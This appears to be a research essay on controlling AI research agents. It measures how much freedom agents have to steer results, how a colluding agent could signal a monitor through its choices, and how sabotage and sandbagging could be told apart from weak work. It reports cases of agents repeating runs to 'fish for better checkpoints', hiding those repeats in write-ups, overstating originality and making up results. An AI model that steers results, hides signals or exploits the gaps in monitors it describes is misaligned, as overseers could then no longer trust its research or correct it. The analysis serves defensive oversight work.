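An agent can use a few steps to change the result of a week's work only if it has options that a reviewer would accept and the result depends on which one it chooses.

### Counting the bits in a small experiment

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the formula for entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in 1948. If an agent picks among five options with equal probability, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it picks one option 90 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 5.32, or 0.67 bits. The agent has five options in both cases, but in the second, someone who always guessed the most common choice would be right 90 percent of the time.

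In a small experiment that compares a new training method with an older one, the agent chooses the older method, called the baseline, and a subset of the data. It sets the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and the batch size, the number of examples the model learns from at each step. It picks a random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. It also chooses the order in which to run six ablations, runs that each leave out one part of the new method.

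| Choice | Options | Bits if all options are equally likely | Bits if the agent takes its usual option 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Batch size | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Random seed | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Data subset | 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Baseline | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Order of six ablations | 720 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Total | 345.6 million combinations | 28.4 | 5.5 |

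These six choices carry at most 28 bits, because entropy is highest when every option is equally likely. Researchers habitually favor some options, which lowers it. In the last column, the agent picks its usual option for each choice 90 percent of the time and divides the remaining 10 percent evenly among the others. The whole experiment is then about as hard to predict as a single choice among 45 equally likely options.

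Adding the bits also assumes that the choices are independent, but someone who doubles the batch size will often raise the learning rate too. If the learning rate followed entirely from the batch size, it would add no bits, and the upper limit would fall from 28.4 bits to 25.8. A real study involves many more than six choices, though, so its total could still be higher.

### A limit on hidden signals

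A colluding agent could use unpredictable choices to send its monitor a hidden signal or to hide that it is steering a result. The entropy of those choices limits how much information the signal can carry, but it is a poor guide to how much the agent can steer the result.

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a strict definition of undetectable hidden content. The choices that carry it must have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary choices, so that even an observer who knows those probabilities can't tell the difference. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) explains that, under this definition, the hidden information can't exceed the entropy of whatever carries it. With the habits in the table, the six choices could carry at most 5.5 bits per study. If honest agents always chose the same way, the choices could carry no hidden information.

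This is an upper limit and doesn't estimate what any model could do. It assumes that the observer knows exactly how honest agents choose. A developer with only a rough idea of how they choose might overlook some unusual choices, so the limit could be higher in practice.

Research is probably more worrying than other work because it gives more cover to an agent that wants a certain result. Hidden signals are less specific to research, since even a short program has some room for them in its names and layout, and silent leniency doesn't require a signal.

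The bits in the table are a misleading measure of how much cover an agent has. The order of the ablations accounts for 9.5 of them but shouldn't affect the result. In the honesty study, deciding whether to count a hedged answer as honest adds at most one bit, yet it could reverse the conclusion. Researchers have to measure how far results move when someone makes different defensible choices.

### Same data, different conclusions

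In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means players with dark skin have twice the odds of getting a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

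The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the factors an analysis adjusts for, such as a player's position. The entropy of this one choice was between 3.9 and 4.3 bits in the sample, depending on how the 29 analyses were divided among the combinations. The teams' ratings of the quality of each other's analyses didn't account for the differences in results, and neither did the analysts' expertise or prior beliefs. So a monitor that judged only whether each analysis was competent would have had little chance of spotting one that someone had steered toward a particular result.

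Researchers can also list the options themselves and try every combination. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) tried 3,072 combinations for a published study of software development. Only six reproduced all four original findings, and about a third supported the opposite of at least one. But in another third, at least one of the statistical models didn't fit the data at all, and a competent analyst would probably have noticed and tried something else. Giving every combination equal weight exaggerates the freedom researchers have, just as it does in the 28-bit count.

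The results of such exercises vary a lot. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reworked a study that used machine learning to classify texts. The effects mostly kept the direction the original study reported. The choice of algorithm accounted for most of the variation, and the other decisions mattered relatively little.

### When the analysts are AI agents

AI agents are cheap enough to repeat such an analysis thousands of times. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer records. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was plausible, some that it was implausible, and others were encouraged to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among the agents with the strongest encouragement than among those told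 it was implausible. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57 percent of the analyses by the most strongly encouraged agents and 23 percent of those by agents with neutral instructions. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could change the results AI agents reported. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and asked all of them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides' reported results was 72 percent as large as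 the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect to find, a gap of 0.008 remained, down from 0.020.

Most of these 160 reports looked sound. Another AI model found no major error in 86 percent of them. Human experts reviewed 40, and 31 of those got approval from at least two of their three reviewers.

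It isn't clear why beliefs affected Bertran and colleagues' agents less. It may be because Miao and colleagues required each of their agents to try 100 models before choosing one, which gave it many results to pick from. That is a more likely reason than Bertran and colleagues' agents all having to estimate the same quantity, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they fixed the quantity too. In both studies, the experimenters supplied the beliefs or the encouragement, so the results show how much room there is to steer an analysis, but not how often a model would do so on its own.

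A monitor that reads the whole record has an advantage over one that reads only the report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they kept exploring. The choices also helped predict the results. Given descriptions of one analysis with a positive result and one with a negative result, a simple classifier would correctly tell which was which 92 percent of the time.

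Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is, which they call the m-value. Let t be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from a large set that passed review. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

An m-value of 0.05 means that only 2.5 percent of acceptable analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. Among the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent that random choice would have produced. The agent runs that produced the comparison set cost about $100.

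A mild tilt in one study wouldn't produce a low m-value, but a developer could apply the same idea across many studies. Suppose ten studies all used analyses from the 30 percent of acceptable ones most favorable to a certain conclusion. If the agents had chosen at random among the acceptable analyses, this would happen about six times in a million. The developer would still have to rule out an unintended bias that copies of one model might share.

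Developers can also leave agents less to decide. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented plan of one of the human soccer teams and let them depart from it where they saw a good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the decisions the plan left open didn't change the conclusion. This was only one plan, but the result suggests that writing down the main choices removes much of the freedom.

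### Seeds and settings

In machine learning, results can differ even when two researchers make all the same decisions, because training and testing involve chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on math problems with 20 random seeds each. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, and varied most on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. These were small models, and averaging over ten runs made the scores much more stable.

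Those seeds affected only the tests, but training seeds can also change results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models given the same additional training with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. But the additional training made models substantially more harmful in every case, so an agent could have used the seed to make the harm look somewhat larger or smaller, but not to hide it entirely.

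In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own answers, then divided the number of problems it could no longer solve by the number it had newly learned to solve. This ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so whether the training seemed to do more good than harm depended on the seed.

Error bars don't necessarily reveal this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which leaves out differences between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a single seed on a noisy measure "a hope, not a bound." Repeating the training helps, but detecting small effects takes many repetitions. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, and a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5 percent significance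 level. A gain of 5 points then takes about 16 seeds for each method, a gain of 3 points about 44, and a gain of 2 points about 99. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. If the honesty study's results varied as much, confirming its four-point improvement would take about 25 seeds for each model.

Useless changes often look useful when tested with a single random seed. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that about one useless change in seven would pass one such check. If the checks were independent, an agent that tried ten useless changes would have a 79 percent chance of at least one apparent success.

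Large effects are much harder to fake or hide. In the same paper's experiments with a small language model, two changes to the training had effects about three and nine times as large as the variation between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and compared ways of filtering the tests. For its larger model, about 17 percent of programs ran out of time or memory with one filter and 49 percent with another, and these shares varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points between seeds.

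How much the random seed matters relative to a design choice can also change within one project. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied how fairly speech models treat different groups of speakers. The seed caused more variation than the design choice under study on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of training data, but on only 6 with 960 hours. An agent therefore has the most freedom to influence the result when the effect is small, the experiment is small, and nobody repeats it. Some safety questions meet these conditions, such as whether a change to training made a model slightly less honest.

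A seed is an awkward tool for steering results, because an agent normally can't tell in advance which seed will give the result it wants, so it has to try several and keep one. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 seeds will be about 9 points above the average, but the full logs will also contain the 19 runs that the agent discarded. Picking a favorable seed therefore shouldn't fool an honest monitor that has those logs, though it can fool someone who reads only the write-up.

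Agents have done this without being told to. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The agent did this to get a higher score, and the researchers found out.

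### How far copies make the same choices

The same project provides some of the best evidence that models use much less freedom than they have. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction and gave the other team none. Claude then sorted the agents' ideas into eleven broad families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The researchers calculated the entropy of the families that the agents were working on at each point.

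Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that the company assigned its agents different starting points to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, and they progressed more slowly and reached a lower final score.

If nine agents each worked on a different family, the entropy would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven worked on self-training and the other two each worked on a family of their own, it would be about 1 bit. These examples are hypothetical, but they show how quickly entropy falls when most agents do the same thing.

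The agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum, so some may have switched to self-training because it was working for others. Their convergence therefore doesn't prove that copies think alike. But when Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of ideas in advance, those ideas also leaned heavily toward self-training, and more sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without eliminating it. This suggests that the agents converged at least partly out of habit.

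The eleven families are also broad. Two agents that both chose self-training could differ in every setting without affecting the family entropy. Smaller choices do vary between copies. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave six models the same data analysis task many times and found that a model's output could differ between runs with identical settings. The study covered only one task, and the models couldn't run their code and revise it.

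In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) studied these smaller choices by extracting the decisions from the code of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the soccer data and 19 human ones, about 18 decisions per analysis. To distinguish disagreement from near-consensus, they calculated the effective number of options for each decision, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of choosing each option. Five equally likely options count as five, but if analysts choose one of them 90 percent of the time and split the rest evenly among the other four, the effective number is only 1.2.

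Only 17 decisions both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and had more than 1.5 effective options. That is a short list for a monitor to check, though 17 two-way choices would allow 131,072 combinations. Some of the AI analyses came from agents that Bertran and colleagues had encouraged to look for supporting evidence, so agents with neutral instructions may disagree on fewer decisions.

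An agent's decisions on these 17 questions didn't predict its conclusion well. On analyses that Balaji and colleagues held back for testing, the decisions explained about 26 percent of the variation in whether the analysis supported the hypothesis, and only 3 percent of the variation in the size of the effect. Miao and colleagues' classifier did much better on the immigration data. How easily a monitor can audit a conclusion from the choices behind it seems to depend a lot on the research question.

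### When an unusual choice stands out

Predictable habits make it easier to notice when an agent departs from them. Suppose honest agents take the usual option 90 percent of the time. A study with 100 choices will contain about ten unusual ones, so one or two are no reason for suspicion. But if the choices are independent, only about 0.2 percent of honest studies will contain 20 or more, so a developer would have good reason to look closely at a study that does. If honest agents chose evenly among all the options, no choice would be unusual, and the developer couldn't use this check.

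Assigning agents different research directions doesn't have to weaken the check. A monitor that has the list of assignments can still notice if an agent works on something else, even though nine agents working in nine directions would look unpredictable to someone without the list. The relevant measure is the entropy of a choice given all the information the monitor has.

The developer can also judge whether a study is suspicious without relying on a copy of the agent, because an ordinary program can count the unusual choices once they are listed. For long runs, an AI model will probably have to extract that list from the code, but this is a more limited job than judging the research and easier for a person to spot-check.

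The check can fail in several ways. Good research sometimes depends on an unusual choice, so an inventive agent would raise false alarms. The usual choice might also be the misleading one. If most researchers test honesty with questions that are too easy, an agent could deliberately choose an easy test without standing out. And if the developer determines what is usual from runs by the same untrusted model, any sabotage in those runs becomes part of the standard. It would help to include runs by people and other models, and runs on questions where the model has no apparent reason to prefer one answer.

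### Measuring the entropy of real research

A developer could measure how much freedom its agents use by giving many fresh instances of one model, perhaps 200, the same research task and instructions, then comparing their decisions. Reports leave out many decisions, so the developer would need to take them from the code, as Balaji and colleagues did. That team could recover only about 64 percent of the decisions from the AI agents' reports and about 53 percent from the human ones.

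The developer would then have to decide which options count as the same. Treating every small difference in code as a new option would make the entropy look too high. Grouping different options together would make it look too low, and the agents would seem to agree when they didn't.

The number of runs also limits what the developer can measure. In 200 runs, at most 200 different combinations can appear, so the sample's entropy can't exceed log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, even if the true figure is 28 bits. The developer would have to estimate the entropy of each decision separately, then work out how much each depends on earlier ones.

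The developer would also need to know which decisions affect a study's conclusion. To find out, agents could take a finished study, change one decision at a time, and repeat the experiment with enough seeds to tell a real difference from chance. The developer should worry most about decisions that honest agents make in different ways and that change the conclusion.

Finally, the developer could repeat the runs with agents told to prefer a certain answer, as Miao and colleagues did. This would show how far agents can move a conclusion while their choices still look honest. Miao and colleagues' agents cost about $1.68 a run because they analyzed existing data. At ResearchGym's budget of $10 to $20 a run, 200 runs would cost $2,000 to $4,000. If each run were an open-ended study that took six days and cost thousands of dollars, 200 runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

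## Whether sabotage can be told from weak research

An agent that wants a study to fail and an agent that isn't very good at research may produce the same flawed paper. The developer can reject the paper either way, but knowing whether the flaw was deliberate helps the developer decide whether to trust the agent's other work, and whether the monitor that passed the paper was lenient or just missed the problem.

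### One failing input or 1,560 runs

If a function is supposed to add up certain numbers in a list, one wrong sum proves that it has a fault, and anyone can reproduce the error by running it on the same list. The error doesn't prove that the programmer meant any harm, but the developer can fix the function without knowing whether they did.

Half-hearted research may show up only as a lower rate of success. Suppose a developer suspects that its agent holds back on safety research. The agent succeeds in 45 percent of its safety projects and 50 percent of similar projects on other subjects. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs the developer needs in each group is about

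n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the factor 7.85, the developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For success rates of 45 and 50 percent, n is about 1,560 runs per group, or 3,120 in total. If the agent succeeded in only 25 percent of its safety projects, about 55 runs per group would be enough. So a developer can detect drastic sandbagging fairly cheaply, but the 3,120 runs needed to detect slight sandbagging would cost $31,000 to $62,000 at ResearchGym's budget of $10 to $20 a run, and over $3 million at $1,000 a run.

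The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. But a developer would probably have the agent attempt each project several times, and some projects are harder than others, so results from the same project would be correlated. With ten attempts per project and a correlation of 0.3, the developer would need 3.7 times as many runs, or about 5,800 per group.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the agent had held back. Safety research contains more fuzzy tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and an honest agent might be worse at those. The developer could give the same projects to a second model and see whether its success rate drops as much. But if the second model succeeded half the time on both kinds of project, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between the two drops would take about 3,100 runs of each model on each kind of project.

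### About forty honest failures for each act of sabotage

If a developer finds a flaw in a study, the chance that it is sabotage depends on how common sabotage and honest errors are. For illustration, suppose agents sabotage 1 experiment in 200 and 20 percent of honest experiments are flawed. Out of 200 experiments, 1 would be sabotaged and about 40 would contain honest errors, so only about 1 in 41 flawed experiments would be sabotage.

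Further evidence can change this. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | honest failure).

Suppose agents train one of the two models carelessly in 60 percent of sabotaged experiments and 30 percent of honest failures. Finding such carelessness doubles the odds of sabotage, so the chance rises from 1 in 41 to about 1 in 21. To make sabotage as likely as not, the developer needs evidence about 40 times as common in sabotage as in honest failure. A line in the agent's reasoning about wanting the study to fail could easily be strong enough. A small sample or a hasty conclusion probably isn't, because honest agents often produce both.

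### How wrong labels distort a monitor's score

Developers use labels to both train and score monitors, so mistakes in the labels affect both. Suppose expert reviewers read 10,000 experiments with the same base rates, including 50 acts of sabotage and 1,990 honest failures. The reviewers correctly label 80 percent of the sabotage (40 experiments) but also mislabel 10 percent of the honest failures as sabotage (199 experiments). Only about 17 percent of the experiments labeled as sabotage are actually sabotage.

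A monitor trained on these labels would mostly learn to flag weak research. If the developer also used the labels to score monitors, one that copied the reviewers' mistakes would get a perfect score. A monitor that flagged all 50 acts of sabotage and nothing else would match only 40 of the 239 cases the reviewers had labeled sabotage. It would appear to catch 17 percent of sabotage, and the developer would count ten of its correct alarms as false.

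The developer could correct the scores if it knew how often the reviewers were wrong. To find out, it would need studies that it already knew were sabotaged or not, such as ones in which it had planted the sabotage. It could also keep only the labels it was sure of, such as those for cases where the agent had written down its plan. But a monitor trained on those labels might learn to catch only agents that write down their plans.

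Uncertainty about how to label results has already made one important measurement almost useless, even on tasks much more clearly defined than most research. In June, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer looking for sabotage in research may have a harder problem, because METR knew which runs were doubtful and the developer may not know which studies to doubt.

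### What weak research looks like up close

Honest experiments by current agents may be flawed more often than the assumed 20 percent when the work is open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two agents whose papers were both clear rejections. One agent studied how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other had to design a detector that warns when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for AI usage, plus separate funds for computing. The original authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

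The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and then dropped them. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, argued that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper about the negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original detector study, called this inference "a huge leap." Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

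The agents gave up early, left money unspent and concluded that the task was impossible. This could look like sandbagging, but the team attributed it to five recurring weaknesses: poor judgment about what makes research good enough to publish, unimaginative responses to problems, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions. Nearly all of these appeared again when the team gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary weakness is the better explanation, because models from two companies are unlikely to both be holding back in the same way.

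The team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs, and its members still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or had become stuck on an early belief. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a more compelling case, but this doesn't show whether an agent deliberately did less than it could. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too soon was similar to cheating. If each flawed study took 50 hours to analyze, 41 of them would take one person about a year, and at the base rates above, only one would be sabotage.

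Experts are also poor at predicting which kind of failure to expect. Before the runs, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agent to select its results to look better. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and gave them up. The team did find five cases in which helper agents had made up or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The description doesn't settle whether the helpers were confused or dishonest, which anyone labeling the cases would need to know.

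Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But even experts who review blind disagree about quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Experts would probably disagree even more about whether someone had made a paper bad on purpose.

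The agents in Epoch AI's October study behaved worse. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a new way to train a model after its initial training. Owen and Bye then compared the results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's method seemed to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but a fair comparison put it at 15 percent because the method slowed training so much. Claude Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not.

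Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats at all. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were in their write-ups.

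The evidence here is about as good as a developer could hope for, because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why. Yet Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of the behavior was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. If it was intentional, it fits the definition of sabotage, since the agents made the work misleading while appearing to do it properly. But they seem to have been trying to raise their score rather than damage the model. A developer has to decide whether that counts as sabotage before it can label anything. A monitor trained to catch agents that inflate their results might also miss one that hides a good result.

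Newer models still produce a lot of weak work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In August, the AI company Prime Intellect reported large gaps between models on a research task with a clear measure of success. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. Careless work is therefore more suspicious from a model that is usually careful, and a developer needs a record of each model's ordinary work to judge this.

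If 80 percent of honest experiments were flawed instead of 20 percent, only about 1 in 160 flawed experiments would have been sabotaged. As agents get better at research, honest failures should become rarer and a flaw should become stronger evidence of sabotage, unless sabotage becomes rarer too.

### Looking for planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. People have done rather badly on these tests. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers found about two on average. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to no training. Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a paper. On two later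 papers, they found 2.71 and 3.0.

The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others. The training made little difference. A later review of the evidence by Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical research, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors.

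AI reviewers have improved, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge because each study plants different errors. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best of five models, identified 39.1 percent of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Litvak also cites a study of papers from eight fields in which the best system found 71.6 percent of the errors.

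Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI reviewers found 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones, but the three strongest systems found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle ones. Most systems raised few clearly false alarms on the original papers, except in their complaints about mathematics. The judges, mostly AI models and checking software, found 30 percent of these complaints clearly false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

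When asked in one sentence for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 working as a coding agent found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions and the same tools, it found 61 percent. It wrote 21 programs to check the papers' mathematics and numbers when given the detailed instructions, and none when given the one-sentence request. So a monitor that seems to be protecting the agent may only need better instructions.

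*ProReviewer* (2026) describes another innocent failure that could look like leniency. It tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one faulty finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer, a system built on a small model, caught 27 percent of the errors. Sometimes it noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review, though it had no obvious reason to protect the papers. If a monitor did the same with another instance's work, a developer might easily read the log as proof of collusion.

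In Litvak's test, seven errors went unfound by every system, and all seven were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. This is worrying because research is often weak due to omissions, such as a comparison nobody ran or a promising idea nobody pursued. A monitor with the full trajectory can check what the agent did, but it still has to work out what the agent failed to do.

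Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times. The repeat runs caught no additional errors, but pooling the results of all the systems raised the total caught from 71 to 93. This supports Drexler's case for varied monitors, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

These experiments probably make the developer's task look easier than it is. The researchers planted specific mistakes that a reviewer could point to. Zubeldia and colleagues left out inadequate experiments, missing controls and questions of interpretation, because these generally lack a clear right answer. Sabotage most resembles weak research in these areas. Reviewers also got credit for finding an error without having to judge whether it was deliberate.

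Tests that involve sabotage give similar results. In Redwood Research's 2026 audit of altered research code, the best AI auditor scored an AUROC of 0.77, and people with AI assistance scored 0.68. AUROC is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1.

An AUROC of 0.77 is much better than guessing, but when sabotage is rare, it is too low for a developer to treat an alarm as proof of sabotage. If the scores for honest and sabotaged work follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with this AUROC that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest work would catch about 27 percent of sabotage. If 1 in 200 experiments were sabotaged, about 1 alarm in 37 would be right. Such an auditor could still help a developer choose what to examine first.

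*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward et al., 2025) found that monitors were good at detecting code sabotage but had more difficulty detecting sandbagging. This would make sense if monitors do best when they can point to something specific. Sabotaged code contains a line that shouldn't be there, while sandbagging may leave only a mediocre result, as many honest attempts do.

### Rejecting bad work without asking why

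A developer often doesn't need to know why work is bad. It can repeat important experiments, give the same question to independent teams, and reject results that fail these checks. This treats sabotage and incompetence the same way, just as a proof checker in mathematics rejects an invalid proof whether or not the error was deliberate. If the base rates above are right, honest failures are about 40 times as common as sabotage, so these checks are also a better use of effort than hunting for saboteurs.

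Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the agents had cheated, but they could see that repeated runs had inflated the scores, so they didn't count those gains. However, they had to check every result, which reduces the value of having agents do the research.

Repetition works best when each run takes little compute and success can be measured as a number. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, AI models tried to reduce the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy. The experimenters scored each solution by running it 200 times. If an agent submits a slow solution or one that worked only by luck, the 200 runs will reveal the problem, and the developer can keep the solution it already had.

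Rejection also works when an agent recommends something. If the agent claims that a new training method makes a model more honest, the developer has a reason to test the claim before using the method. The developer doesn't have to adopt the method until the test succeeds, so a false claim wastes some time and computing.

Motive still matters when judging the agent's other work. If a study failed because the agent was careless, the developer can give it clearer instructions or a larger budget. If the agent sabotaged the study, every earlier study by the same model is in doubt, including those that passed review. Rechecking them all after each flawed study would take far too much work, so the developer needs at least a rough estimate of how likely sabotage is. It can base this estimate partly on tests of whether models sabotage work when they have the chance.

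### When the wrong answer is "no effect"

Rejecting bad work protects a developer much less against false negatives, where a study reports no effect although there is one. If an agent wrongly reports that a method works, someone will probably try to use it and may discover the error, but if the agent reports that a method doesn't work, people usually move on.

Claude Fable 5.1 came close to producing such a result in Epoch AI's study. Unlike the first two models, it probably had SDPO in its training data. According to Owen and Bye, it tried to build the method, got several negative results and gave up. The researchers knew SDPO worked because others had already shown it. If SDPO had been the agent's own new idea, the developer might have concluded that it didn't work. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 failed on purpose, but an agent that did could have left the same record.

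Small studies produce false negatives even when the agent does everything else right. Suppose a new safety method raises the share of tasks in which a model admits its mistakes from 50 to 60 percent. By the formula above, an agent needs about 385 runs with the method and 385 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 50 runs of each, the chance is only 17 percent. If two independent teams repeated the study at that size, there would still be a 57 percent chance that all three studies missed the improvement. Agreement between teams is therefore weak evidence if they all ran too few tests.

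Suppose agents test 1,000 safety methods in this way, and 100 of them bring such an improvement while the rest do nothing. With 50 runs per group, the agents would miss about 83 of the 100. They would still be right about nearly all the useless methods, so about 91 percent of their 960 or so negative results would be correct. A developer that rechecked ten of these might find one mistake or none and think the research was reliable, although it had missed most of the methods that work. If an agent also deliberately reported a negative result for a method that works, that result would be one of about 84 false negatives.

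A developer may also act on a negative result. Suppose an agent tests whether a new model deceives people and finds no sign of it. If the model deceives people in one run out of 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 runs, it would see nothing 74 percent of the time. The developer might then release the model, and there would be less pressure to question the report because the news is good.

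A developer can make negative results more informative by requiring agents to report the range of effects that the data allow instead of just "no effect," though this won't reveal an agent's motive. If the model admits its mistakes in 25 of 50 runs with the method and 25 of 50 without it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points. That range shows that the study can't rule out a large improvement. With 385 runs of each, the range shrinks to about 7 points either way.

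The developer can also require a positive control, which tests whether the experiment detects an effect known to be real. If an agent can't get SDPO to work, the developer can learn little about a new method from the agent's failure to get it to work. A successful control is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the agent took as much care with the new method as with the known one. To check that, the developer needs someone else to try the new method, preferably a person or a different model.

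If each run cost $10, repeating one study with 385 runs in each of its two groups would cost $7,700. Repeating all 960 negative results would cost about $7.4 million and recover about 66 of the 83 lost methods. A developer that can't afford this has to choose which results to repeat. If it asks the same model that ran the studies to choose, the model could keep a false negative from being discovered by not selecting it.

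## Whether instances of one model would cover for each other

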